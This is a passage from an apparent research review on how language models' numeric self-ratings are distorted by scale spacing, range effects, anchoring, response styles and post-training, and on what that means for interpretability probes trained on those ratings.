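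Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then measured how unequal the steps were by having them place the eleven numbers along a line so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. Their index of non-linearity divides the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, so it is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. The average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the checks, after corrections for low effort and for people who had meant to make the gaps equal.

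That is fairly mild, but the happiness example reverses at an index of only about 0.07. Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-analysed 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals. Plausibly uneven steps could reverse the sign of about 25 percent of the results, and allowing any spacing that keeps the order raised this to about 60 percent. Most results therefore keep their sign when the unevenness is plausible, though a quarter is a large share for anyone relying on a single comparison. The relative sizes of effects were less reliable than their signs.

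It is less clear which steps are wider. In an earlier survey, Kaiser and Lepinteur had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and later give it in feet and inches. The top of the scale covered a wider range of heights than the steps around 3 and 4. When they told some people to treat a life-satisfaction scale as linear and compared their answers with everyone else's, the lower steps seemed slightly wider.

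These results are about people, and a model that writes mostly 90, 95 and 100 may space its ratings much less evenly. A version of the height test would work for models. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate the length of their last response from 0 to 9, and a researcher could compare such ratings with the true lengths. The result would apply to happiness ratings only if the model spaced them the same way as its length ratings.

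### Unequal steps in a probe's labels

Least squares takes the spacing of the labels literally. To see the effect, number the possible ratings from 1 to $K$ in order, and let $\Delta_k$ be the numerical gap between rating $k$ and the next one up. Let $d_k$ be 1 if the model's rating is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. Any rating is then the lowest value plus all the gaps below it:

$$r = r_{\min} + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Delta_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Delta_k\, w_k .$$

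Here $w_k$ is the least-squares probe for predicting whether the rating is above $k$. Kaiser and Lepinteur use the same decomposition for regression coefficients. It applies to a probe because least-squares weights are linear in the labels, and it also holds for ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

If all the $w_k$ point in the same direction, the spacing changes only the length of $w$, and unequal steps do little harm. This happens when the activations are normally distributed and the rating depends on them only through a single state, as in the example of the ceiling. If the rating drops below 3 when a user mentions a death but rises above 8 when a user says thank you, the $w_k$ point in different directions. The widths of the steps then determine how much each cause contributes to the probe.

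When a model rates in round numbers, one step between the values it uses can be very wide. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confidence ratings, of which 20 are 50, 380 are 90, 400 are 95 and 200 are 100. The 20 low ratings account for 72 percent of the variance. A probe that only distinguished those 20 cases from the rest would have an $R^2$ of 0.74. If the researcher relabelled the four values as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same probe would have an $R^2$ of 0.11.

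Neither set of labels is right by default. The wide gap below 90 is appropriate if the model's confidence really drops sharply in those 20 cases, but misleading if the model simply writes 50 when a question is badly formatted. A researcher can fit the $w_k$ separately, and if they agree, the spacing hardly matters. But with only 20 ratings of 50, the probe for the lowest step would be too noisy for a useful comparison.

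## Range effects and anchoring

People can rate the same state 5 on one occasion and 3 on another, depending on what else they are judging and what numbers they have just seen. When ratings shift like this, knowing how wide each step of the scale is doesn't help much. Researchers have begun to look for similar shifts in language models, mostly in ratings of things outside the model, such as the length of a line or the quality of a summary.

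### How people put numbers on magnitudes

In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens had people assign numbers directly to sensations, a method known as magnitude estimation. The experimenter might show a light, call its brightness 10, and ask people to number other lights in proportion, so that one that looked twice as bright would get a 20. Average responses followed a power law,

$$R = a S^{\beta},$$

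where $S$ is the physical intensity, $R$ is the response, $a$ is a constant that depends on the units, and $\beta$ is an exponent that differs between senses. For brightness the exponent was about 0.33, so ten times as much light roughly doubled the rating. For electric shock it was about 3.5, so doubling the current multiplied the rating by about eleven.

Stevens's exponents, which he treated as facts about the senses, also depend on which stimuli the experimenter chooses. Suppose people always spread their numbers over a factor of ten. If the brightest light is 100 times as intense as the dimmest, the fitted exponent is $\log 10 / \log 100 = 0.5$. If it is only ten times as intense, the exponent is 1. Real observers only partly adjust their numbers to the range of stimuli, but that is enough to make exponents from different experiments hard to compare.

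The psychologist Poulton catalogued such biases in a 1979 review and a 1989 book. In the range equalising bias, people use a similar range of numbers for wide and narrow sets of stimuli. In the centring bias, they match the middle of the response scale to the middle of the stimuli they see. The spacing bias comes from treating stimuli as evenly spaced, and the frequency bias from treating them as equally common. The logarithmic response bias appears when people are allowed to use large numbers, because they tend to go up in ones as far as ten and in tens after that. In transfer bias, people carry over a habit from an earlier task.

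Poulton's list also includes the contraction bias, a pull towards the middle. *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks* traces it to Harry Hollingworth, who briefly showed people square cards and, after a short delay, had them pick out a card of the same size. They picked cards that were too large when the original was small for the set, and too small when it was large. The usual explanation is that people combine their impression of the card with a reference size, such as the average card. In a Bayesian version,

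$$\hat{x} = k x + (1-k)\mu, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

where $x$ is the impression, $\mu$ is the average of the set, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true sizes and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in the impression. Leaning on the average is sensible when memory is poor, because it makes errors smaller overall. If sizes average 5 with a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1, then $k$ is 0.8 and an impression of 9 becomes an estimate of 8.2. With a noise variance of 4, it becomes 7.

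Rating scales can produce the same effect. In *Research Methods to Avoid Bias in Categorical Ratings of Brightness*, Fotios and Houser (2009) present evidence of possible contraction bias in brightness ratings and link it to the order of the stimuli and to the range and anchors of the response scale.

### Range and rank

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, predicts a rating from the whole set of cases that a person judges. According to the theory, people compromise between two ways of using a scale. They divide the distance between the lowest and highest cases into equal parts, and they also try to use each part of the scale equally often. The predicted judgement, from 0 to 1, is

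$$J = wR + (1-w)F .$$

The range value $R$ is the case's distance from the lowest case, divided by the distance between the lowest and the highest. The frequency value $F$ is the same calculation on ranks, so it is the case's rank minus 1, divided by the number of cases minus 1. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two.

Take a case of strength 4 with $w = 0.5$. Among cases of strength 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, its range value is $3/9 = 0.33$. It ranks fourth of five, so its frequency value is $3/4 = 0.75$, and

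$$J = 0.5(0.33) + 0.5(0.75) = 0.54 .$$

In a second set, with strengths 1, 4, 8, 9 and 10, the case of strength 4 still has a range value of 0.33, but it is now the second weakest, so its frequency value is 0.25 and $J = 0.29$. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same case gets 4.9 in the first set and 2.6 in the second. The two sets have the same extremes, so the whole difference comes from the case's rank.

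The theory also predicts the average rating of a set. *theories of contextual judgement*, an explainer on these models, gives it as

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar{s} - m}{r},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average strength, $m$ is the midpoint between the extremes and $r$ is the distance between them. On the 0 to 9 scale, the first set averages 3.75 and the second 4.95. A scale that simply turned strength 1 into 0 and strength 10 into 9 would have given averages of 3.0 and 5.4, so context has halved the difference. A rater who went entirely by rank would give both sets an average of 4.5, however different they were.

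Judgements also shift when the quantity has a correct answer. Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum (1990) had people look at squares of black and white dots and judge the percentage of each colour. People overestimated small percentages and underestimated large ones. The size of these errors depended on the distribution of percentages in the set, in the direction that range-frequency theory predicts. Varey and colleagues suggest not taking judgements of probability at face value either. By analogy, a confidence rating of 80 could partly reflect how easy the other questions were.

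### Magnitude estimation by language models

Some models show a similar contraction. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tested language models on estimating length, location, distance and duration. When Llama-4 Maverick estimated the ratio of two line lengths, its answers leaned towards the centre of the range of stimuli, as people's typically do. The paper reports that capable models tend to combine information much as a Bayesian observer would, although some highly accurate ones do not.

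A pull towards the average case differs from a pull towards the middle of the scale. If every line in an experiment is long, a pull towards the average makes the shorter ones seem longer, while a pull towards the middle of the scale makes them seem shorter. Models may also show the second kind, since *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models that graded text avoided extreme scores. Confidence ratings fit neither pattern, because they cluster at 90 and above. Perhaps a model's ratings are pulled towards the answers it gives most often to a particular kind of question, wherever those are on the scale.

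Researchers have also run psychophysical tests on models' activations. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the magnitude, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs about 204 to notice a difference from 200. A logarithmic representation would produce this pattern, since it puts 100 and 102 as far apart as 200 and 204. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compared logarithmic and linear accounts of how activations encode magnitudes, and the logarithmic account fitted better in all 96 combinations of model, domain and layer.

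The activations and the behaviour did not always match. The Llama model in the study could distinguish magnitudes about as finely as people do, but the Mistral model did not produce a human-like result. Both models had logarithmic representations of time and space, yet they did no better than chance when asked which of two times or distances was greater. In the patching experiments, early layers affected the models' approximate comparisons, but the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, had no effect. A well-ordered magnitude in a late layer may therefore have nothing to do with the model's judgement, so neat geometry is not a good basis for choosing which layer to probe for self-ratings.

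### One case in a fresh conversation

A researcher can ask for each rating in a fresh conversation so that the model does not see the other cases. The model may still compare each case with some reference point, however, and that reference point may differ between cases.

In a 1999 study by Michael Birnbaum, one group of people rated how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and a separate group rated 221. The average rating was higher for 9. Presumably nobody in either group thought that 9 was larger than 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 brings to mind other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

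*Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) found that this explanation was wrong for this pair of numbers. With 444 people and Birnbaum's original scale, the study got the same result, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. When people answered by moving a slider without numbers, the order reversed, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221 after conversion to the same units. The order also reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000. On the original scale, 54.5 percent of people had rated the number 9 as exactly 9, apparently because they thought they were meant to compare it with the numbers on the response scale. They could not rate 221 as 221 because the scale did not go that high.

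Leong and colleagues then tested numbers that suggest a comparison more strongly, again with sliders. The number 9 averaged 2.43 and 009 averaged 1.94, because the extra zeros bring to mind numbers in the hundreds. A minus sign had a larger effect, with −2 averaging 2.37 and 2 averaging 1.58. Someone judging −2 has to think of negative numbers, among which it is fairly large, while someone judging 2 may think only of positive ones. Birnbaum's general warning therefore still holds, although separate groups won't always reverse the true order, and it is hard to predict when they will.

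A language model that rates each case in a fresh conversation seems to be in much the same position as these groups, though this is an inference, since Leong and colleagues tested people. The model can only compare the case with what it finds in the case itself, the wording of the scale and whatever it learned in training. Because a single model gives all the ratings, there are no chance differences between groups of people. But the model carries nothing over between conversations, so it can't keep its ratings consistent as a person who had seen both numbers could.

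Suppose a model rates its interest as 7 after alphabetizing a bibliography and as 6 after answering a question about how eyes evolved. The 7 may mean that the task was interesting for a formatting job. Happiness ratings might also depend on what the model compares an event with. It might rate its happiness as 5 after a message about a minor burn, because it compares the news with serious injuries, and as 4 after a message about a decent lunch, because it compares the lunch only with other pleasant events.

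*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports the closest test in models. Nine models trained beyond text prediction rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, with each outcome presented in isolation. The researchers simulated 30 participants per model and fitted a power curve to the ratings, as Stevens did. The exponents for gains and losses ranged from 0.01 to 0.37.

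If the curve is a simple power law, winning £12 would feel 4.5 times as good as winning £0.20 at the highest exponent, and only 4 percent better at the lowest. At the lowest exponent, even a little noise would hide the effect of the amount won. A rater with nothing to compare the money with might well produce such flat ratings, but so might one that always uses a small part of the scale, and exponents from isolated ratings can't show which explanation is right. The task also asked how an imagined outcome would feel, so it tests knowledge about feelings at least as much as any current state of the model.

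### Anchors and earlier ratings

Anchoring is the tendency of a number people have already seen to pull their later judgements toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. People watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 after the 10 and 45 after the 65. A common measure of the effect divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors, which here gives $20/55 = 0.36$. The measure is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do.

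A person's own last answer can have a similar effect. When people rate a series of sounds, each rating tends to move towards the one before it. John Baird, David Green and Duncan Luce found in 1980 that the previous estimate explained about two-thirds of the variability in loudness estimates when successive sounds were similar. *The cost of asking* reports an effect on opinions too. In its four experiments with 868 people, evaluating one item in an organisational survey consistently changed the evaluation of the next. Such effects could also occur when a researcher asks a model about happiness, interest and focus in turn and leaves its answers in the conversation.

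Findings on anchoring in language models conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a comparison of 11 models in which Huang and colleagues found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

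The measured effect of an anchor also depends on whether the rating is the model's written digit or its expected digit. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how anchors changed the probabilities six open models gave to possible answers, as well as which answers they wrote. The anchors mostly shifted the probabilities in the predicted direction, by amounts that varied widely between models. An anchor could therefore move a model's expected digit while its most probable digit stays the same. The expected digit picks up small changes in a state better than a written digit does, and it will also pick up small effects of anchors.

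Some of the conflict may come from differences in confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when confident but wrong, and remained susceptible when unsure, even if accurate. The paper concludes that anchoring depends on how strongly a model favours its current answers over others. If that is true of self-ratings, a model that divides its probability among 4, 5 and 6 should be easier to anchor than one that puts nearly all of it on 5. Ratings of unfamiliar states might then be the most vulnerable to anchoring.

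These experiments used facts, prices and similar quantities, but researchers could easily adapt them to self-ratings. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), for example, gave 12 older models estimation questions, with an irrelevant high or low number in one of eight positions in the preceding text. A researcher could keep this layout and end by asking the model to rate its interest. Ordinary conversations also contain such numbers. A user might mention giving a film 8 out of 10 shortly before the researcher asks how happy the model is.

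### Score ranges and worked examples

Grading text resembles self-rating because the model has to turn a judgement into a digit on a stated scale. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of digits affects the grades. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families scored summaries of news articles on four 5-point scales that differed only in their starting number. The dataset has 1,600 summaries with human scores, and Fujinuma set aside a tenth for tuning. If a model used only each digit's position on the scale, its scores would agree with the human scores equally well on all four scales.

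The rank correlations with human scores for coherence were far from equal:

| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.245 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.370 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.355 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.349 | 0.336 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.02 to 0.05 either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. No scale was best for all three models. The 1 to 5 scale worked best for both Qwen models but was the second worst for Llama.

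Part of the cause seems to be that models favour particular digits. On the 2 to 6 scale, Llama models of two sizes mostly answered 4, while smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2. Fujinuma assigned the lowest score whenever an output contained no readable number, which may have added to the Qwen models' 2s. But the Qwen models also favoured 2 on the 0 to 4 scale, where 2 is the middle score and people most often gave 3. This tendency to give particular digits differs from the range effects Parducci described, which come from the other cases being rated.

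Fujinuma reduced the bias by subtracting a weighted copy of a smaller model's log-probabilities from those of the main model, so that their shared biases would partly cancel out. With the best pairings, the average correlation across the four scales rose from 0.392 to 0.438 for the 14B Qwen model and from 0.344 to 0.375 for the 8B Llama model. The method would be harder to interpret for self-ratings, because two related models may respond similarly to the user's mood or even share an internal state, and the subtraction would remove part of that along with the bias.

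An example score in the prompt can also act as an anchor. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, identify a bias from the score that the prompt gives to a reference answer, along with biases from the order of the scoring rules and the symbols used for scores. A self-rating question contains an example score if it explains its format with "for example, 7" or describes a typical 3.

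Replacing a numeric scale with yes-or-no questions can also shift a model's answers. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values. When the models rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5 percent of ratings were on the supporting side, compared with 60.7 percent of their yes-or-no answers. The models ranked the statements similarly in both formats, so the difference is mainly in where they set the threshold between support and opposition.

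### Which labels each bias would shift

Nearly all the evidence from models so far concerns things outside the model, such as lines, facts, prices and summaries. The money experiment comes closer, but it concerned imagined feelings. The closest evidence on a model's ratings of its own state is Dai and Wang's finding that confidence ratings stay near the top when the scale starts at 60. That finding concerns the scale's limits and doesn't show whether other cases or earlier numbers affect self-ratings. The consequences below hold only if self-ratings behave like models' other ratings.

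A bias that is the same for every case does little harm to a probe. Suppose an example rating in the prompt pulls every rating a fifth of the way towards it, so that $r = 0.8 s + 0.2 A$, where $s$ is the state on the scale from 0 to 9 and $A$ is the example. Changing the example from 2 to 8 raises every rating by 1.2 points. If all the prompts contain the same example, the shift goes into the probe's constant term and the probe's direction stays the same. But a comparison of two models' average ratings would be off by 1.2 points if one model's prompt used 2 as the example and the other's used 8.

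If the example varies at random between conversations, its effect on the probe depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Activations from the reply come before the rating question and can't encode its example, so the anchor acts as random error in the probe's labels. If the state has a standard deviation of 2 and the examples are equally often 2 and 8, this probe predicts the ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.88, and its output correlates perfectly with the state. A probe trained on activations from the start of the answer, which can encode the example, could reach an $R^2$ of 1.0, but its output would correlate with the state at only 0.94.

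The influence of earlier ratings is harder to avoid, because they come before both the question and the reply. Suppose the model's states are independent from turn to turn, and each rating equals the current state plus half the previous rating. A probe that can decode both the current state and the previous rating from the activations predicts the ratings perfectly, but its output correlates with the current state at 0.87. This problem affects any series of labels collected in one conversation, unless the researcher deletes each rating before continuing.

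Range effects matter most when a researcher puts many cases into one prompt and then pools the ratings from several prompts. In the two sets of five used above to illustrate Parducci's theory, the pooled ratings still correlate with strength at 0.97, but at equal strength, cases from the first set get about 1.1 points more on average. If the set a case belongs to can be decoded from the activations, the probe will learn that gap. It would still order cases within a set quite well, but comparisons between sets would be misleading. This problem would arise, for example, with confidence ratings for a block of hard questions and a block of easy ones.

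Separate conversations avoid this problem but may hide real differences between kinds of task. Suppose a model's interest is 2 points higher in science questions than in formatting jobs. If the model rates each task only against others of its kind, both kinds get the same average rating, and a probe that can tell them apart learns to subtract the 2-point difference. In the earlier coding example, the ratings had the opposite effect and created a gap that did not exist.

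Contraction toward the average by a fixed proportion only scales down the probe's weights. Contraction becomes a problem when a model is less certain about some kinds of case than others, because the Bayesian account predicts more contraction for those cases. For example, two cases could both have a state of 8 in a set that averages 5. If one rating keeps 80 percent of its distance from the average and the other keeps 50 percent, the ratings are 7.4 and 6.5, and the probe may treat this gap as a difference in the state. Models' confidence in their self-ratings would help show which kinds of case are at risk. The spread of probability over the digits gives a first indication of that confidence.

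## Response styles and trained self-descriptions

People use rating scales differently even when there are no other cases or earlier numbers to sway them. Some agree with nearly everything, and others rarely choose ratings far from the middle. Lee Cronbach called such habits response sets in 1950. Hans Baumgartner and Jan-Benedict Steenkamp called them response styles when they compared them across countries in 2001.

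Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it claims. Extreme responding means preferring the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding means preferring its middle. Socially desirable responding means giving answers that make a good impression. It depends on what the question is about as well as on habits of using the scale, so it is the hardest of these styles to separate from an honest answer.

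### Reverse-worded questions

Suppose two models each rate their interest in a conversation as 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. In a fresh copy of the conversation, a researcher asks each model to rate its boredom. One answers 2, which fits its 7 for interest. The other answers 6. It seems to give high numbers to both questions, so its 7 for interest is weaker evidence that it is interested.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this idea as a model of how a rating $x$ comes about:

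$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon .$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the trait or state of interest, $b$ is the rater's lean towards high or low numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The sign $k$ is 1 for an ordinary question and −1 for a reverse-worded one, such as a boredom question in a study of interest. The state moves the answers to the two kinds of question in opposite directions, while the lean moves them in the same direction. If $F$ is the average answer to ordinary questions and $R$ the average answer to reverse-worded ones, the estimates are

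$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m .$$

With a midpoint of 4.5, the model that answered 7 and 2 has an estimated interest of 7 and no lean. The model that answered 7 and 6 has an estimated interest of 5 and a lean of 2 points.

The calculation assumes that boredom is the exact opposite of interest. If a model could be high on both, its estimated lean would partly reflect that. The two questions also don't detect the other response styles. An extreme responder with an interest of 6 might answer 9 for interest and 0 for boredom, which gives an estimated interest of 9 and no lean. A midpoint responder with the same interest might answer 5 and 4, which gives an estimated interest of 5. A model that has learned to sound engaged would rate its interest high and its boredom low, just as an interested model would.

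### Leaning towards yes or no

People answering surveys tend to acquiesce, meaning they agree with a statement regardless of its content, and a common estimate of the effect is about 10 percent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five language models do the same on nine legal classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In the neutral version of a task, the model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid. An acquiescent model would choose "valid" more often when the question suggested that answer.

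In English, all five models did the opposite. When the choice became a yes-or-no question, the number of answers against the proposed option rose by 31 to 203 percent, and when it became a "do you agree" question, by 29 to 187 percent. German and Polish showed no common pattern. In German, for example, the yes-or-no wording raised the number of such answers by 132 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 24 percent for GPT-4o. Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that signals agreement or disagreement.

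The answers to "do you disagree" don't support that conclusion well. Llama 3.1 8B chose the proposed option 2,915 times in the neutral English version, so consistent answers would have included 2,915 "no"s when it was asked whether it disagreed. It answered "no" only 1,390 times. Braun reports an increase because Braun compares that figure with the 479 times the model chose the other option. All five models answered "no" less often than consistency required. The English results therefore look more like a lean away from whichever option the question names. The proposed option also always came first in the neutral version, so the results might also reflect a preference for the first option there, and neither explanation resembles human acquiescence.

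Models also lean in different directions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some strongly favouring "yes" and others strongly favouring "no". Only 9 did better than chance both when "yes" was right and when "no" was right.

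One explanation for human acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, is that people don't like to contradict someone who seems to have authority. A model may favour an answer for different reasons, such as how often it followed similar questions in training, so there is little reason to expect its bias to run in the same direction. If a model leans towards low numbers, correcting its ratings downwards, as a researcher might for people, would make the error worse.

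### Fifty-six models and a personality test

Meyer and colleagues used reverse-worded questions to find out how much of the difference between models' psychological profiles comes from such leanings. They gave 56 models trained to follow instructions a 300-item questionnaire on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each model rated each item from 1 to 5 in a new conversation. For neuroticism, 33 items are worded like "I worry about things" and 27 are reverse-worded, like "I keep my cool". The researchers compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people.

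If traits and leans vary independently between respondents, the measurement model gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the leans and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the traits. The two averages should therefore correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in their traits and positively when they differ mainly in their leans. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models.

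With enough items to average out the noise, the lean accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is this correlation. For neuroticism, that is 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in models.

Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations range from 0.55 to 0.74, which still makes the lean's share 78 to 87 percent. Leaving out the reverse-worded items that contained a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either.

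A lean toward one end of the scale can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Psychologists usually take agreement between items as a sign that the items measure something in common, but a model that leans high on every item looks consistent if all the items point the same way. Meyer and colleagues tested this on the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk preference, which included choices between gambles as well as questionnaires. The more reverse-worded items a measure had, the less its items agreed, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 measures in models and −0.41 in people. In models, the average correlation between items was 0.61 when nearly all of them pointed the same way, and close to zero when the two directions were balanced.

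Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a general tendency to agree can't be the cause. Larger open models leaned only slightly less, and none of those trends was significant. The ten proprietary models leaned less. Their typical lean matched a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice a typical person's on openness and extraversion.

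These shares all describe differences between models, whereas a probe learns from differences between one model's ratings. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's lean was stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire, and the probe's constant term would absorb a constant lean. Their result is therefore a bigger problem for comparisons of models' average ratings, such as those from Anthropic's welfare interviews, than for a probe fitted to a single model. The result also leaves out socially desirable responding, which the calculation counts as part of the trait.

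### What post-training adds and suppresses

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, shapes how the model presents itself. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) propose that it has two separate effects. In what they call persona installation, the model acquires a warm, absorbed character that finds life meaningful. In attribution gating, it learns not to claim experiences that seem unsafe for an assistant, such as distress, loss of control or an ambition for power. They describe gating as socially desirable responding "by proxy", because the people who prepare the training data manage the impression the model gives.

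The questionnaire had 24 items for each effect, and both scales ran from 0 to 1. Items written for the persona scale include "Even little things can make me happy", and those for the gated scale include "I find it hard to relax". The sample was 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations, and 67 models could be compared before and after post-training.

The persona score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average change was positive in every organisation. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference with ordinary personality questionnaires. The six post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than the base versions, and most of their trait scores varied less when the researchers repeated the questions.

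The size of the rise in the persona score is uncertain. Base models can't follow a chat format, so Plisiecki and colleagues restricted these models' answers to the numbers on the scale, while most post-trained models answered in an ordinary chat. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of training and format. Base models also answered less consistently, and random answers move a score towards the middle of the scale, which may account for some of the rise. Acquiescence alone is a less likely explanation. On both scales, 20 of the 24 items point the same way, so a general increase in agreement would have raised both scores about equally, but the gated score rose by only 0.04 on average.

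That average is small, but the changes ranged from −0.39 to +0.41, so the case for gating rests on other comparisons. Among base models, size was almost unrelated to the gated score (a correlation of 0.11). Among post-trained models, larger ones produced fewer claims of having the gated experiences (−0.42). The same trend appeared in 11 of 14 series of post-trained models from a single generation, so larger models probably did not score lower just because they were newer. The researchers had not planned this analysis and say it needs confirmation on new models.

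They also asked models to answer as a typical person would. In an earlier round with 41 chat models, the quarter with the lowest gated scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 for themselves and 0.47 for the simulated person. The highest quarter endorsed them at 0.54 and 0.58. In the clearest case, post-training lowered the gated score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 0.47 to 0.08, and the gap between its answers for a person and for itself rose from −0.02 to 0.37.

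Plisiecki and colleagues read this gap as a sign that the models withhold claims they could easily produce. But a model that had no state resembling distress, and knew that people often feel distress, would give the same answers if it reported accurately. So the gap shows that the model distinguishes itself from a person, but doesn't establish whether its denials are true.

The researchers leave open whether gating changes a model's behaviour or only its report, though they take the frequent refusals of highly gated models as a hint that it changes only the report. If so, a distress rating near zero is weak evidence about the model's activations, whereas the rating could be accurate if training also changed the underlying state.

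Gating also seems to depend on how a question describes the state. When the researchers rewrote persona items in functional terms, using phrases such as "I process", the items stopped tracking the rest of the scale. When they asked about functional analogues of feelings, the models' persona scores correlated at only 0.43 with their scores on the ordinary questions. A rating of happiness and a rating of "your functional analogue of happiness" may therefore label different things.

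### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*) reported a strong link between how models describe themselves and what they do. We would expect little connection if self-descriptions were only a trained way of speaking. The researchers gave four models 2,250 character prompts that set how much of a trait to show on a nine-level scale. Under each prompt, the model answered a personality questionnaire and wrote social media posts, and separate software rated the personality in the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with those ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

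Both measures came from the same prompts, so much of the correlation may only show that the models could follow one instruction in two kinds of text. Posts written in character are also close to self-description. Han and colleagues tested 12 post-trained models on tasks that are less like self-description. The models played a card game that measures risk-taking, associated names from different social groups with good or bad attributes, rated their confidence in factual answers, and responded to users who disagreed with them about moral dilemmas.

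Only about 24 percent of the associations between the models' self-reported traits and their behaviour were significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 percent of its associations in the expected direction. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

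The questionnaire may have been part of the problem. Broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore added questions about particular behaviours, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models on similar tasks, asking the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. For each model, they correlated its answers with its behaviour across 54 combinations of settings such as temperature and system prompt, then averaged the results.

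| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Reports across conversations | Behaviour across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Social stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

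The broad traits predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation as the task, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the honesty, card-game and giving-in tasks. The specific questions did much better, but they predicted giving in to the user only when they were asked in the same conversation as the task. When the researchers separated the two, the models' reports stayed fairly similar but their behaviour changed. The earlier answers had apparently shaped the behaviour they seemed to predict.

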